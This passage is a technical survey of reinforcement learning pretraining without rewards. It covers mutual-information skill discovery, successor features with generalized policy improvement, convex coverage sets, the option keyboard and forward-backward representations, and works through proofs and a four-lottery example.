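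The published proof has a gap. It uses calculus to derive the best new occupancy in the adaptation step, which is proportional to $d_0(s)\,e^{r(s)}$, but doesn't require that any policy can achieve this occupancy. For example, suppose that in the lotteries x and y are worth 10, z is worth 0, and adaptation starts from the even average. The formula then puts 0.002% of the time in z, but every action leads to z at least 2% of the time.

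The theorem still holds, by a different argument. For any reward, the agent can move to that reward's best occupancy. Its regret is then zero, leaving only the distance moved, so $L(d_0, r)$ is at most the distance from $d_0$ to the furthest policy.

Some reward makes the agent pay that much. Let $d^+$ be the furthest achievable occupancy from $d_0$, and let the reward be $r(s) = \log\big(d^+(s)/d_0(s)\big)$. The best return is at least $d^+ \cdot r$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(d^+\,\|\,d_0)$. So wherever the agent moves, it pays at least

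$$d^+ \cdot r - d \cdot r + \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_0) = \mathrm{KL}(d^+\,\|\,d_0) + \mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d^+) \ge \mathrm{KL}(d^+\,\|\,d_0).$$

If $d^+$ is zero in some state, the logarithm is minus infinity there, but we can get as close to the bound as we like by using a large enough negative reward in that state. Every occupancy in this argument is achievable, which closes the gap.

We still have to choose $d_0$ to minimize the distance to the furthest policy. The identity used for the lotteries, with $q = d_0$, shows that the skills' average distance from $d_0$ is $I(s;z) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar d\,\|\,d_0)$. The furthest policy is at least that far away, so its distance is at least $I(s;z)$. Choosing $d_0 = \bar d$ achieves this lower bound, because no policy is further from $\bar d$ than the skills are.

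### What the theorem buys

In the lotteries, the best starting point is to play A, B and C a third of the time each. On "avoid z" this earns 0.67 before any adaptation, much less than playing A would. The guarantee covers the adaptation that follows, and it depends on how we weigh reward against distance. If the reward for avoiding z is 1, the agent that minimises $L$ stops at an occupancy that still ends in z about 16% of the time, because going further would increase the distance by more than the return. If the reward is 10, the agent goes all the way to D. These are the same task on two scales, and the theorem doesn't determine which scale is right.

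The theorem's ranking of hard and easy rewards is also odd. Its worst case for the lotteries is the reward $\log(d_A/\bar d)$, or the same with B or C. By Bayes' rule, $d_z(s)/\bar d(s)$ equals $p(z \mid s)/p(z)$, so if DIAYN's second network estimates $p(z \mid s)$ correctly, this is the reward skill A was trained on. The agent already has the best policy for that reward and could use it at once. The task "avoid z" counts as easy under the theorem, because D is closer to the average than any other action, even though the stored skills do worst on that reward.

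A more serious problem is that the agent moves directly from one occupancy to another. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this describes a very strong, hypothetical learning algorithm. To do this, the agent would have to know how each change in its policy affects where it spends its time. An ordinary algorithm instead makes actions more or less likely depending on how well they turned out when it tried them. As we saw for exploration, an agent that plays only A, B and C never learns about D, however close D's occupancy is to the average.

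The theorem's guarantee doesn't reflect this problem. If the agent plays A and B about 28% of the time each, C 34% and D 10%, its average occupancy is again one third in each outcome, and the guarantee is the same. But this agent tries D in one episode out of ten and can learn from experience that it is the safest choice. Two starting points with the same guarantee can therefore differ in whether ordinary learning ever succeeds.

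*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) extends the geometric argument from skills to ordinary actions. The agent learns action probabilities that bring its average next state as close as possible to the furthest next state that any action produces. An ordinary algorithm can start from this policy, but the argument has the same weakness. The lotteries involve only one choice, so the method again plays A, B and C a third of the time each and never tries D.

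### Starting from a skill instead

Practical methods seldom start from the average. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the agent chooses one skill and goes on training it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues therefore consider the theorem's starting point impractical. They measure the distance between the best occupancy for a task and the nearest skill, and take the worst case over tasks. They also reverse the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence, and in the lotteries that changes the answer:

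| Starting point | KL from D to the start | KL from the start to D |
|---|---|---|
| Average of A, B and C | 0.321 | 0.681 |
| Skill A | 0.802 | 0.479 |

The theorem uses the middle column, where the average is the better starting point. Yang and colleagues use the last column, where skill A is better. A designer would want to know how many episodes the agent needs to learn D, but neither column shows this. Until there is a theorem about the number of samples needed, the choice between the two starting points has to be tested by experiment.

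### Using the skills as they are

Ji and colleagues prove a guarantee for an agent that uses its best skill without adapting it. They draw each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. The best skill's return, averaged over these rewards, is at least about half the mutual information in nats. This holds for any set of skills, including one that doesn't maximize mutual information.

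For A, B and C the bound is 0.35, while the true average is about 1.25. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the bound was tightest when the agent had strong control over a few distinct outcomes, and it loosened as the number of outcomes grew. Adding D would raise the true average by only about 0.0008. The guarantee is therefore consistent with our earlier finding that D hardly matters for random rewards under an even prior, but it gives no assurance to a designer whose tasks are mostly about avoiding z.

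The bound doesn't imply that more mutual information is better, and Ji and colleagues construct a counterexample. Two skills that start from one state each reach their own outcome with certainty, which gives 0.69 nats of mutual information and an average return of 0.80. Three skills that start from another state each reach their own outcome about 77% of the time, which gives only 0.39 nats but a higher average return of 0.95. Part of that advantage comes from the scale of the rewards, whose variance is 3 for the three skills and 2 for the two. With equal variances, the two certain skills have a slightly higher return. But if the three skills succeed 79% of the time, their return is higher even with equal variances, and their mutual information is still much lower.

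Ji and colleagues prove that, in continuous spaces, mutual information can grow without limit while the difference in return between skills stays arbitrarily small. Suppose a robot has a thousand skills, each of which stops at a different point within the same millimetre. An observer with perfect sensors can always tell which skill has run, so the mutual information is high. But for any reward that changes smoothly with position, all the skills earn nearly the same return. Whether mutual information is a useful objective for a robot therefore depends on which states count as different, which the designer has to decide by choosing the features or the distance measure between states.

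### Exploration and experiments

The geometric results assume the polytope is known. In an unfamiliar environment, the agent also has to find out what it can reach, and making skills distinguishable doesn't necessarily lead it to do so. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a five-state environment in which only one opening action reveals an unknown fact about the transitions. Every set of skills that maximises DIAYN's objective in the worst case discovers this fact with probability at most one half. The result concerns the finished skills, and the agent may have discovered the fact during training. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on skill learning to collect the data.

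*Unsupervised skill discovery with contrastive intrinsic control* (Laskin, 2022) reports that in early experiments on URLB, a benchmark for pretraining without rewards, skill-learning methods did significantly worse than methods that reward prediction errors or varied data. This result doesn't contradict the minimax theorem, because the agents in the benchmark can't adapt in the way the theorem assumes.

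*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the benefit of skill learning in the features the network learns while telling skills apart. It analyses methods that guess the skill from the change between two successive states, and argues that sufficiently varied skills let the network recover the underlying features of the environment. It also disagrees with DIAYN's use of a reward for random actions to spread the skills out. A policy that acts completely at random behaves the same way for every skill, so the network can learn nothing from it. If this account is right, the agent may benefit more from keeping the features than the skills.

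## Building a set of policies that covers a family of rewards

Mutual-information skills can leave out a useful policy because their objective does not depend on which rewards are likely. The designer often knows something about the later rewards. For a delivery robot, they may all depend on parcels delivered, energy used and collisions, even if nobody has decided how much each should count. We can write these quantities as a vector of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ and restrict the rewards to weighted sums $r_w(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot w$. The agent then has to prepare for every weight vector $w$ instead of every function on the states.

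### Evaluating one policy on every reward

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, define the successor features of a policy $\pi$ as the discounted total of each feature after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

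Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the return is the same weighted sum of their totals:

$$Q^\pi_w(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w.$$

So $d$ numbers per state-action pair are enough to evaluate the policy on every reward in the family. Each feature behaves like a reward, so any standard method for predicting returns can learn its total.

Averaging over starting states and first actions gives one vector $\psi^\pi$ for the whole policy. With one feature per state, this vector equals the policy's occupancy up to a factor of $1-\gamma$. With fewer features, it is a projection of the occupancy. The achievable vectors then form a polytope in $d$ dimensions, and the agent needs at most one policy per corner.

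With successor features, the agent can compute exactly how well each stored policy does on a new reward, but this doesn't give it a good policy if all the stored ones are bad.

### Combining stored policies

The simplest way to use a set of policies is to compute $\psi^i\cdot w$ for each and run the one with the highest return. Zahavy and colleagues call this the set-max policy. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) instead makes the comparison again in every state:

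$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\,\max_i\ \psi^i(s,a)\cdot w.$$

Barreto and colleagues prove that the GPI policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state. Suppose the agent takes one GPI action and then follows the stored policy with the highest predicted return. It does at least as well as if it had followed any stored policy from the start, because that policy's first action was among the actions it could choose. The same argument applies in every later state.

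For example, suppose the robot in the flat has one policy for staying in the kitchen and another for staying in the bedroom. It starts in either room with equal probability, and the new reward is 1 in both rooms and 0 in the hall. The set-max policy sends the robot to the kitchen wherever it starts. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and leaving the bedroom always works, the robot earns 9.55 on average. With GPI, it stays where it is and earns 10.

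If the stored policies are optimal for the weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, Barreto and colleagues can also bound the regret on a new $w$:

$$Q^*_w(s,a) - Q^\pi_w(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j\|w-w_j\| + \epsilon\Big).$$

Here $\phi_{\max}$ is the length of the longest feature vector and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the predicted returns. Changing the weights from $w_j$ to $w$ changes the reward at each step by at most $\phi_{\max}\|w-w_j\|$, and so changes any policy's return by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that bound. The factor of 2 arises because the change can both lower the old policy's return and raise the new best policy's return. Di Ventura and colleagues add a term for rewards that the features fit only approximately.

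Barreto and colleagues suggest solving enough rewards that every weight vector is close to one whose reward has been solved. This works for a few features, but with ten, getting within 0.1 of every weight vector of length 1 requires solving billions of rewards. Even then, the bound allows a loss of 0.2 on the normalised scale if feature vectors have length at most 1. Many neighbouring rewards share a best policy, which the bound does not take into account, so an agent that chooses carefully which rewards to solve can manage with far fewer.

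In Barreto and colleagues' experiments, an agent moved through four rooms and picked up objects of three kinds, whose values changed 250 times. Its average return was more than twice that of a method that reused old policies without successor features, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. The agent kept learning during each task, so the result is evidence of faster learning more than of the ability to do well on a new task without further learning. In another test, they trained a simulated arm on four targets, and it also improved on eight others. But its features included the distance to all twelve targets, so training on the four also taught it to predict what mattered for the other eight.

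### Preparing for the worst reward

Zahavy and colleagues allow every weight vector of length at most 1 and look for the set of policies with the highest worst-case value,

$$\min_{\|w\|\le 1}\ \max_i\ \psi^i\cdot w,$$

where they multiply the successor features by $1-\gamma$. Their algorithm adds one policy at a time:

1. The agent draws a random reward and learns the best policy for it.
2. It finds the weights under which the best stored policy does worst. This is a convex problem, which standard software solves quickly.
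3. It learns the best policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. If the new policy earns more on them than every stored policy, the agent stores it and returns to step 2. Otherwise it stops.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that each added policy strictly raises the worst-case value, and that when the algorithm stops, no single further policy could raise it. Adding several at once wouldn't help either, because no policy beats the stored ones on the last reward from step 2, and that reward limits the worst-case value of any larger set.

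Swapping the minimum and the maximum shows that the worst-case value is minus the distance from the origin to the nearest mixture of the stored vectors $\psi^i$. So the algorithm can stop as soon as some mixture of stored policies reaches the point of the polytope closest to the origin. A few policies may be enough, even if the polytope has thousands of corners.

In a grid world with five features, the algorithm reached the best possible worst-case value after three iterations. It also did well on average over 500 random rewards, although it wasn't designed for that. It needed four policies to reach a value that two simpler rules reached with seven (practising one feature at a time) and nine (practising random rewards). With simulated bodies, it produced clearly different gaits and postures without using the benchmark's own rewards.

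### The worst-case rule and the four lotteries

We can now give the four lotteries one feature per outcome, so that an action's successor features are its probabilities of x, y and z. As we saw earlier, an agent that has stored A, B and C gets its lowest return when the reward penalises all three outcomes equally, with weights of $-1/\sqrt3$ each. Every action, including D, then earns $-0.577$, so the new policy is no better than the stored ones and the algorithm stops without adding D.

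Zahavy and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. If every policy's successor features are non-negative and add up to 1, no set of policies has a worst-case value above $-1/\sqrt d$. The set A, B and C already reaches that limit, but it still has a regret of 0.03 on "avoid z", which has weights $(0,0,-1)$.

The rule can also stop with a much worse set. If the random reward in step 1 favours A or B, as it does about 65% of the time, the agent ends up with A, B and C. If it favours C or D, the agent adds the other one and stops, because a mixture of 64% D and 36% C already ends equally often in x, y and z. This agent never learns A, so if the designer then rewards only x, it earns 0.49 when it could have earned 0.90.

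Zahavy and colleagues also tried requiring the weights to add up to zero, which excludes the reward that penalises everything equally. This led to more diverse policies in the grid world. The constraint doesn't help an agent that has A, B and C, because the worst permitted reward is then zero for every outcome, and all four actions tie again.

### Covering every reward

A convex coverage set contains an optimal policy for every weight vector in the family. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* builds one for weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. It does this by adapting an algorithm from multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of agents with several competing goals.

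The algorithm, called optimistic linear support, relies on the shape of the best stored return, $\max_i \psi^i\cdot w$, as a function of $w$. Each stored policy is the best one in some region of weights, and within that region the best stored return is linear. The optimal return is convex in $w$, because it is the maximum of many linear functions. Regret is the optimal return minus the stored one, so it is convex within each region and must be largest at one of the region's corners. The agent therefore has to check only these corner weights:

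1. The agent puts the $d$ rewards that value a single feature in a queue.
2. It takes the most promising reward from the queue, learns the best policy for it, and records the policy's successor features.
3. If these are new, it computes the new corner weights and removes those that the new policy has made obsolete.
4. For each new corner weight, it calculates an upper limit on the possible gain and adds the weight to the queue with that priority. The limit comes from a linear programme, which looks for the best successor features that don't contradict the optimal returns already found.
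5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

If each policy the agent learns is exactly optimal, the final set covers every weight vector. If each one is optimal to within $\varepsilon$, the final regret is at most $\varepsilon$. The same guarantee holds if the agent stops early, once no possible gain exceeds $\varepsilon$.

In the lottery example, the agent trains on the three single-outcome rewards and finds policies A, B and C. It also learns that no policy can reach x, y or z more than 90% of the time. One of the new corner weights is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$, which is the task "avoid z" at half scale. A and B both earn 0.475 there, but as far as the agent knows, some policy might earn 0.90, so it adds this reward to the queue with a possible gain of 0.425. When the agent practises it, it finds D, which earns 0.49. It then checks the weights where D ties with A or with B, finds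 nothing better, and stops once the queue is empty.

Restricting the weights to be non-negative excludes rewards that penalize a feature. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* treats the restriction as harmless because rescaling a reward doesn't change which policy is best, but rescaling can't make a negative weight positive. In the lotteries, every action ends in exactly one outcome, so we can add a constant to all three weights until none is negative without changing which policy is best. This doesn't work for a robot that may either collect or avoid an object. The designer can give it a negated copy of each feature, but that doubles $d$.

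These are the results for the sets we have seen, if the agent runs whichever stored action is best for a reward of length at most 1:

| Stored actions | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret | Best action for every reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D | −0.577 | 0.60 | No |
| A, B, C | −0.577 | 0.037 | No |
| A, B, C, D | −0.577 | 0 | Yes |

Worst-case value doesn't distinguish the three sets, but worst-case regret does. In this example, worst-case regret equals the straight-line distance from the missing action to the nearest mixture of the stored ones. For the set containing A, B and C, it is slightly more than the regret of 0.03 on "avoid z" because the worst case occurs when the designer also rewards x and y. Full coverage is the strictest of the three targets. A convex coverage set has to include D, even though a designer who can accept a regret of 0.04 doesn't need it.

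### What full coverage costs

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* reports experiments in which the worst-case rule also stopped too early. In one, a submarine must trade off the value of ten treasures against the time it takes to reach them. Once the worst-case agent had solved the reward with the lowest attainable return, it learned nothing new. In a larger four-room environment, it was ahead for the first five iterations and then levelled off, while optimistic linear support kept improving. With a simulated arm and four targets, optimistic linear support solved the problem after five iterations, and the competing methods hadn't matched it after fifteen.

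Convex coverage sets are hard to build because the number of policies often grows exponentially with the number of features. The number of corner weights also grows exponentially. Even a small set can take many rounds of training, because the agent only finds out that a reward needs no new policy by training on it.

GPI can reduce the number of policies that need to be stored. In the submarine task, the full set has ten policies, and optimistic linear support took 13 iterations to store them all. With GPI, three stored policies were enough to reproduce all ten. This result is for one task, though, and the general theorem guarantees optimality only once the set is complete. For an incomplete set, there is only a bound based on the distance to the nearest solved reward or on the regret of the stored policies, whichever is smaller.

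### Why GPI finds D, and when it wouldn't

The table is for an agent that runs a stored policy unchanged. With GPI, an agent can find D even if it has stored only A. Its successor features have an entry for each first action. Because the first action settles the outcome, the entry for D is $(0.49, 0.49, 0.02)$ whatever the stored policy would do later. For "avoid z", the agent compares the entries of all four actions and picks D. This requires an accurate entry for D, which the agent can learn only from data about D. If it tried D ten times while practising A, the entry is as unreliable as the log with ten tries was.

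GPI also finds D easily because the agent makes only one decision. Suppose instead that the agent can choose A, B, C or a door. Behind the door it can choose any of the four actions, but the extra step multiplies the return by 0.99. The stored policies play A, B and C in both places. For "avoid z", playing A at once earns 0.95, while going through the door and then following a stored policy earns at most $0.99\times0.95$, or about 0.94. GPI therefore picks A or B at once, although going through the door and playing D would earn 0.97. GPI would choose D if the agent were already behind the door, but it doesn't send the agent there because it predicts the door's return by assuming the agent will follow a stored policy afterwards.

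### The option keyboard

The option keyboard (Barreto et al., 2019) lets the agent use GPI with different weights in each state. A second learned policy, the meta-policy, chooses these weights. In the door example, the meta-policy can start with weights that penalise x, y and z equally. These weights favour delay, so the agent goes through the door. The meta-policy then switches to the weights for "avoid z", and the agent plays D without needing any stored policies beyond A, B and C.

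*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for choosing which policies the agent should store for such a keyboard. The method starts with a single policy and trains the meta-policy on corner weights. For each corner weight, it then checks whether some action would earn more than anything the keyboard can do. If so, the keyboard can't express the best policy for that weight's reward. The agent learns a new base policy for one of the rewards that failed the check, and the process repeats until all the corner weights pass.

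Alegre and colleagues prove that the finished keyboard can act optimally for every reward in the family, with no more base policies than a convex coverage set has. It can also express the best policy for some rewards that are not weighted sums of the features, as long as that policy acts in each state as the best policy for some weighted sum would. In one such task, the agent had to collect all objects of one kind before touching any of another. It still had to train a new meta-policy, but it succeeded, whereas a standard agent that learned from scratch failed.

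In a simulated mine with three features, the method came close to the best possible return with two or three base policies. In a task where a robot arm moves a block, its lead over optimistic linear support with GPI widened as the number of features rose from two to eight. Both methods had the same number of interactions with the environment, even though the keyboard used half of its interactions to train the meta-policy. But as the number of features grew, the agent's choice of base policies mattered less, and picking rewards at random did almost as well. Alegre and colleagues attribute this to the keyboard itself, which can express more policies with more features to weight.

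Counting base policies overstates the saving. The theorem guarantees only that there are no more base policies than policies in a convex coverage set, and the count leaves out the meta-policy, which takes the weights $w$ as input and must produce the right behaviour for all of them. That one network now has to hold much of what the agent used to store in separate policies. Alegre and colleagues report that total computing time was still similar to or lower than that of competing methods.

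## Learning one network that returns a policy for each reward

The option keyboard relies less on stored policies and more on a network that takes the reward weights as input. Universal successor features and forward-backward representations go further and represent every policy with one learned function. Given a reward, the agent converts it into a vector $z$, passes $z$ to the function and follows the policy it returns.

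### Where the reward enters

The successor measure of a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted time it spends in each pair $(s',a')$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$M^\pi(s,a,s',a') = \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr\big(s_t=s',\,a_t=a' \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\big).$$

It has a separate row for each starting pair, and each row adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Averaging the rows over the policy's starting pairs and multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives the occupancy. The return is the time spent in each pair multiplied by the reward there:

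$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} M^\pi(s,a,s',a')\,r(s',a'), \qquad\text{or in short}\qquad Q = Mr.$$

For example, when the robot leaves the hall for the kitchen and stays there, with $\gamma=0.9$, it spends 1 unit of discounted time in the hall and 9 in the kitchen. If each step in the kitchen has a reward of 1, the return is 9. If the designer later gives each step in the hall a reward of $-2$, the same row gives a return of 7, with no new experience.

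For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward, so the return for the sum of two rewards is the sum of their returns. This doesn't hold for the best achievable returns, because a different policy is best for each reward. From the hall, the robot can earn a return of 9 when the kitchen is rewarded and about 8.8 when the bedroom is, but still only 9 when both are. The agent therefore needs the successor measure of a different policy for each reward.

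### Universal successor features

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, train one network for a whole family of policies $\pi_z$. The network predicts the successor features $\psi(s,a,z)$ of $\pi_z$, and the policy is defined by the same predictions:

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a\ \psi(s,a,z)\cdot z.$$

If the reward is exactly $\phi\cdot w$ and the predictions are exact, then $\pi_w$ is optimal. When $z=w$, $\psi(s,a,w)\cdot w$ is the return of $\pi_w$ on this reward, and $\pi_w$ always picks the action that maximizes it. No change of action in any state can therefore improve $\pi_w$, which makes it optimal by a standard result of dynamic programming.

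Universal successor features also solve the earlier door example, where generalized policy improvement failed. They predict what happens if the agent follows the policy for the current reward. For "avoid z", that policy plays D behind the door, so the prediction for going through is $0.99\times(0.49, 0.49, 0.02)$. This has a value of 0.97, and the agent goes through.

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) points out that setting $z=w$ gives a universal value function, a network that takes the task as input and predicts the best return. Keeping $z$ and $w$ separate also lets the agent evaluate the policy for one reward on another reward. Borsa and colleagues use this to combine the network with generalized policy improvement, comparing the predictions for several values of $z$ on the same $w$.

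When a reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, the agent uses the closest weighted sum, found by linear regression. Di Ventura and colleagues show that this increases the regret by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest gap between the two rewards. With $\gamma=0.98$, a gap of 0.01 can increase the regret by up to 1, when the highest possible return is 50.

So the features have to suit the later rewards, and even features that describe the state well may not do so. The coordinates $x$ and $y$ fully describe a point in a maze, but a weighted sum of them can only reward going as far as possible in one direction, not stopping at a goal in the middle. On a ring of 100 places, two features, the sine and cosine of the angle, are enough for an optimal policy to reach any place.

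Touati and colleagues compared ten ways to get features without a reward. On one maze dataset, features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress states and reconstruct them, scored 4. Laplacian eigenfunctions, which are features that change as little as possible from one step to the next, scored 707. The autoencoder could reconstruct the state perfectly by keeping the coordinates, so its training didn't require it to learn anything else.

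### The forward-backward representation

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid choosing features in advance by approximating the successor measure itself. Their forward-backward (FB) representation consists of two functions. $F(s,a,z)$ describes where the agent will go from $(s,a)$ if it follows $\pi_z$, and $B(s',a')$ describes a pair as a destination. Both return $d$ numbers. Let $\rho(s',a')$ be the share of the training data that consists of the pair $(s',a')$. The functions form an exact FB representation if, for every $z$,

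$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s',a') = F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a')\,\rho(s',a'), \qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)\cdot z.$$

When a reward $r$ arrives, the agent computes the average of reward times $B$ over the training data,

$$z_r = \sum_{s',a'} \rho(s',a')\,r(s',a')\,B(s',a'),$$

and follows $\pi_{z_r}$. Touati and Ollivier prove that this policy is optimal for every bounded reward. Substituting the factorization into $Q=Mr$ gives, for any $z$,

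$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = F(s,a,z)\cdot\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,r(s',a')\,B(s',a') = F(s,a,z)\cdot z_r.$$

When $z=z_r$, the return of $\pi_{z_r}$ on the reward is $F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$. In each state, $\pi_{z_r}$ chooses the action that maximises this return, so it is greedy for its own value function and, as before, optimal.

The lotteries show what $\rho$ does. Suppose half of the recorded outcomes are x and a quarter each are y and z. Let $B$ be $(1,0,0)$ for x, $(0,1,0)$ for y and $(0,0,1)$ for z. For action D, $F$ is each outcome's probability divided by its share of the data, or $(0.98, 1.96, 0.08)$. The vector for "avoid z" is $(0.5, 0.25, 0)$, and its inner product with $F$ is 0.98, D's true return. If the designer computed the vector from evenly distributed outcomes instead, it would be $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0)$. With the same $F$, that vector encodes a reward that values y twice as much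 as x, and the agent would choose B.

Rewards can be combined by adding their vectors, but not by adding their best policies. To reach the nearer of two goals, the agent uses the sum of their $B$ vectors. To reach a goal while avoiding some other states, it subtracts a multiple of those states' $B$ vectors from the goal's. $F$ takes $z$ as an input because it has to supply the right policy for the combined vector.

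### How FB relates to successor features

In an exact FB representation, $F$ is the successor features of $B$, up to a fixed linear transformation of $B$. The important difference from other successor features is how the agent learns them. If it learned features $\phi$ and successor features $\psi$ together, requiring only that $\psi$ predict the future totals of $\phi$, it could satisfy this perfectly by setting both to zero. Setting $F$ and $B$ to zero doesn't work because together they must predict the successor measure, which is never zero, since the agent always spends time somewhere. TD-JEPA, a newer method that Di Ventura and colleagues describe, also trains both parts together, but it predicts features instead of the successor measure.

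Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact FB representation exists in any finite environment if $d$ is at least the number of state-action pairs and every pair occurs in the data. In their construction, $B$ gives each pair its own coordinate, so $z$ lists every pair's reward, weighted by $\rho$. $F(s,a,z)$ is the successor measure of an optimal policy for those rewards, so $F$ is again a catalogue of all optimal policies, written as a function. FB is practical only if a network can compress this function. With a smaller $d$, some different rewards also share the same $z$.

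Armengol Urpí and colleagues gave $B$ only a few chosen quantities as input. If these are the robot's coordinates and $F$ still receives the full state, an exact representation covers even rewards for being at a single spot or at either of two spots. Successor features built on the coordinates cover only rewards that are weighted sums of the coordinates.

### How errors affect the return

A trained network satisfies the factorization only approximately. Touati and Ollivier define the error $\varepsilon$ for the policy that the agent will actually use. For every starting pair $(s,a)$, they require

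$$\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\left|F(s,a,z_r)\cdot B(s',a') - \frac{M^{\pi_{z_r}}(s,a,s',a')}{\rho(s',a')}\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The factor $\rho$ outside cancels the one inside, so $\varepsilon$ is a number of time steps. It is the difference between the predicted and the actual discounted time in each pair, added up over all pairs. The regret from any state is then at most

$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\|r\|_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

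where $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of the reward.

The proof first bounds the difference between the predicted return $F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$ and the policy's true return. This difference is at most $\varepsilon\|r\|_\infty$, because each misplaced unit of time changes the return by at most $\|r\|_\infty$. The predicted returns are also the exact optimal returns for another reward, which differs from $r$ by at most $2\varepsilon\|r\|_\infty$. Changing the reward by this much at every step changes the optimal return by at most $2\varepsilon\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. Adding the two errors gives a total no larger than the stated bound.

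The bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is very small. With $\gamma=0.98$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on regret is $150\,\varepsilon$ and the largest possible return is 50. The bound guarantees regret of at most 5% of that return only if the agent misplaces at most 1/60 of a time step out of 50, or one part in 3,000. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 1/3 of a step, the bound is 50, which is already the largest possible regret.

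Touati and Ollivier also prove a more detailed bound that depends only on errors at pairs at most one step off the optimal path. This bound explains how a policy can do well when the general bound is useless. The designer can't use it to decide where to train harder, though, because the optimal path depends on the unknown reward. For continuous spaces, they prove a version for rewards that change gradually with position. Predicting a position a millimetre from the robot's true one then counts as a small error, whereas the definition above treats the two positions as completely different.

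None of these bounds gives the amount of data or training needed to reach a given $\varepsilon$. They also assume that $\rho$ is positive everywhere. If a policy visits a pair that is missing from the data, the right-hand side of the factorization is zero there, so no choice of $F$ and $B$ can make the two sides equal.

### Training

The agent can't measure $M^{\pi_z}$ directly, so it uses a consistency condition, called a Bellman equation. The time it will spend in $(s',a')$ from $(s,a)$ is 1 if these are the same pair, plus $\gamma$ times the time it will spend there from the next pair. Let $(s,a,s_1)$ be a recorded transition, let $a_1=\pi_z(s_1)$, and draw $(s',a')$ separately from the data. Touati and Ollivier minimise

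$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s',a') - \gamma\,\bar F(s_1,a_1,z)\cdot \bar B(s',a')\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s,a)\big].$$

The squared term makes successive predictions agree. The last term raises the prediction for the pair the agent is in now. Without it, $F=B=0$ would be a perfect solution. This term comes from the "1 if these are the same pair". When we expand the square and average over $(s',a')$, only the case $(s',a')=(s,a)$ contributes to it, and $\rho$ cancels. The agent therefore learns from every transition without knowing $\rho$, even though two pairs drawn at random from a continuous space almost never coincide.

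Touati and colleagues count time from the next state instead of the present one, so the last term in their loss contains the next state. Their training loop repeats these steps:

1. The agent draws 1,024 transitions from the data. It compares each transition with the states in all the others, which gives about a million pairs per step.
2. It draws a vector $z$ for each transition. Half of the vectors have a random direction, and half are $B(s)$ for a random recorded state $s$, which is the vector for reaching that state. All have length $\sqrt d$ when they enter $F$, since multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy.
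3. It computes the loss and adjusts $F$ and $B$. The bars in the formula mark target networks, which are copies whose parameters follow the trained networks slowly. Without them, each adjustment would immediately change the target that the agent is trying to match.
4. It penalises $B$ if the average of $BB^\top$ over the data differs from the identity matrix. Doubling $B$ and halving $F$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so without this penalty their scales could drift.
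5. It trains a policy network to choose the action that maximises $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$.

Touati and Ollivier's version has a finite number of actions, so the agent can compare them all. During training, it chooses actions at random but favors better ones, because always taking the best one would make the targets change abruptly. A robot's motors accept a continuous range of commands, so a robot needs the separate policy network, usually called the actor. Touati and colleagues also train two copies of $F$ and use the lower prediction, which makes the actor less likely to learn actions whose value is overestimated.

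The full loss trains $F(s,a,z)\cdot z'$ for all combinations of $z$ and $z'$, although the policy uses only $z'=z$. Touati and colleagues therefore add a second loss for that case, but report only a modest gain.

Expanding the square also produces a constant that the agent can't compute and therefore leaves out. This is a serious practical weakness, because the designer can't tell how far the loss is from zero. Even if the loss falls steadily, $\varepsilon$ could be a sixtieth of a step or ten steps.

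### The circle between representation and policy

$F$ predicts where $\pi_z$ goes, but $\pi_z$ chooses the action that maximises $F(s,a,z)\cdot z$, so the agent can't finish learning either one first. In the earlier door example, with the task of avoiding z, suppose that $\pi_z$ plays A everywhere at the start of training.

The agent correctly predicts that going through the door is worth 0.94, which is less than the 0.95 for playing A at once. It learns from the data that D is worth 0.98 behind the door, so $\pi_z$ switches to D there. The prediction for the door is now out of date, because it describes a policy that plays A behind the door. After more updates, the prediction rises to 0.97, and $\pi_z$ goes through the door.

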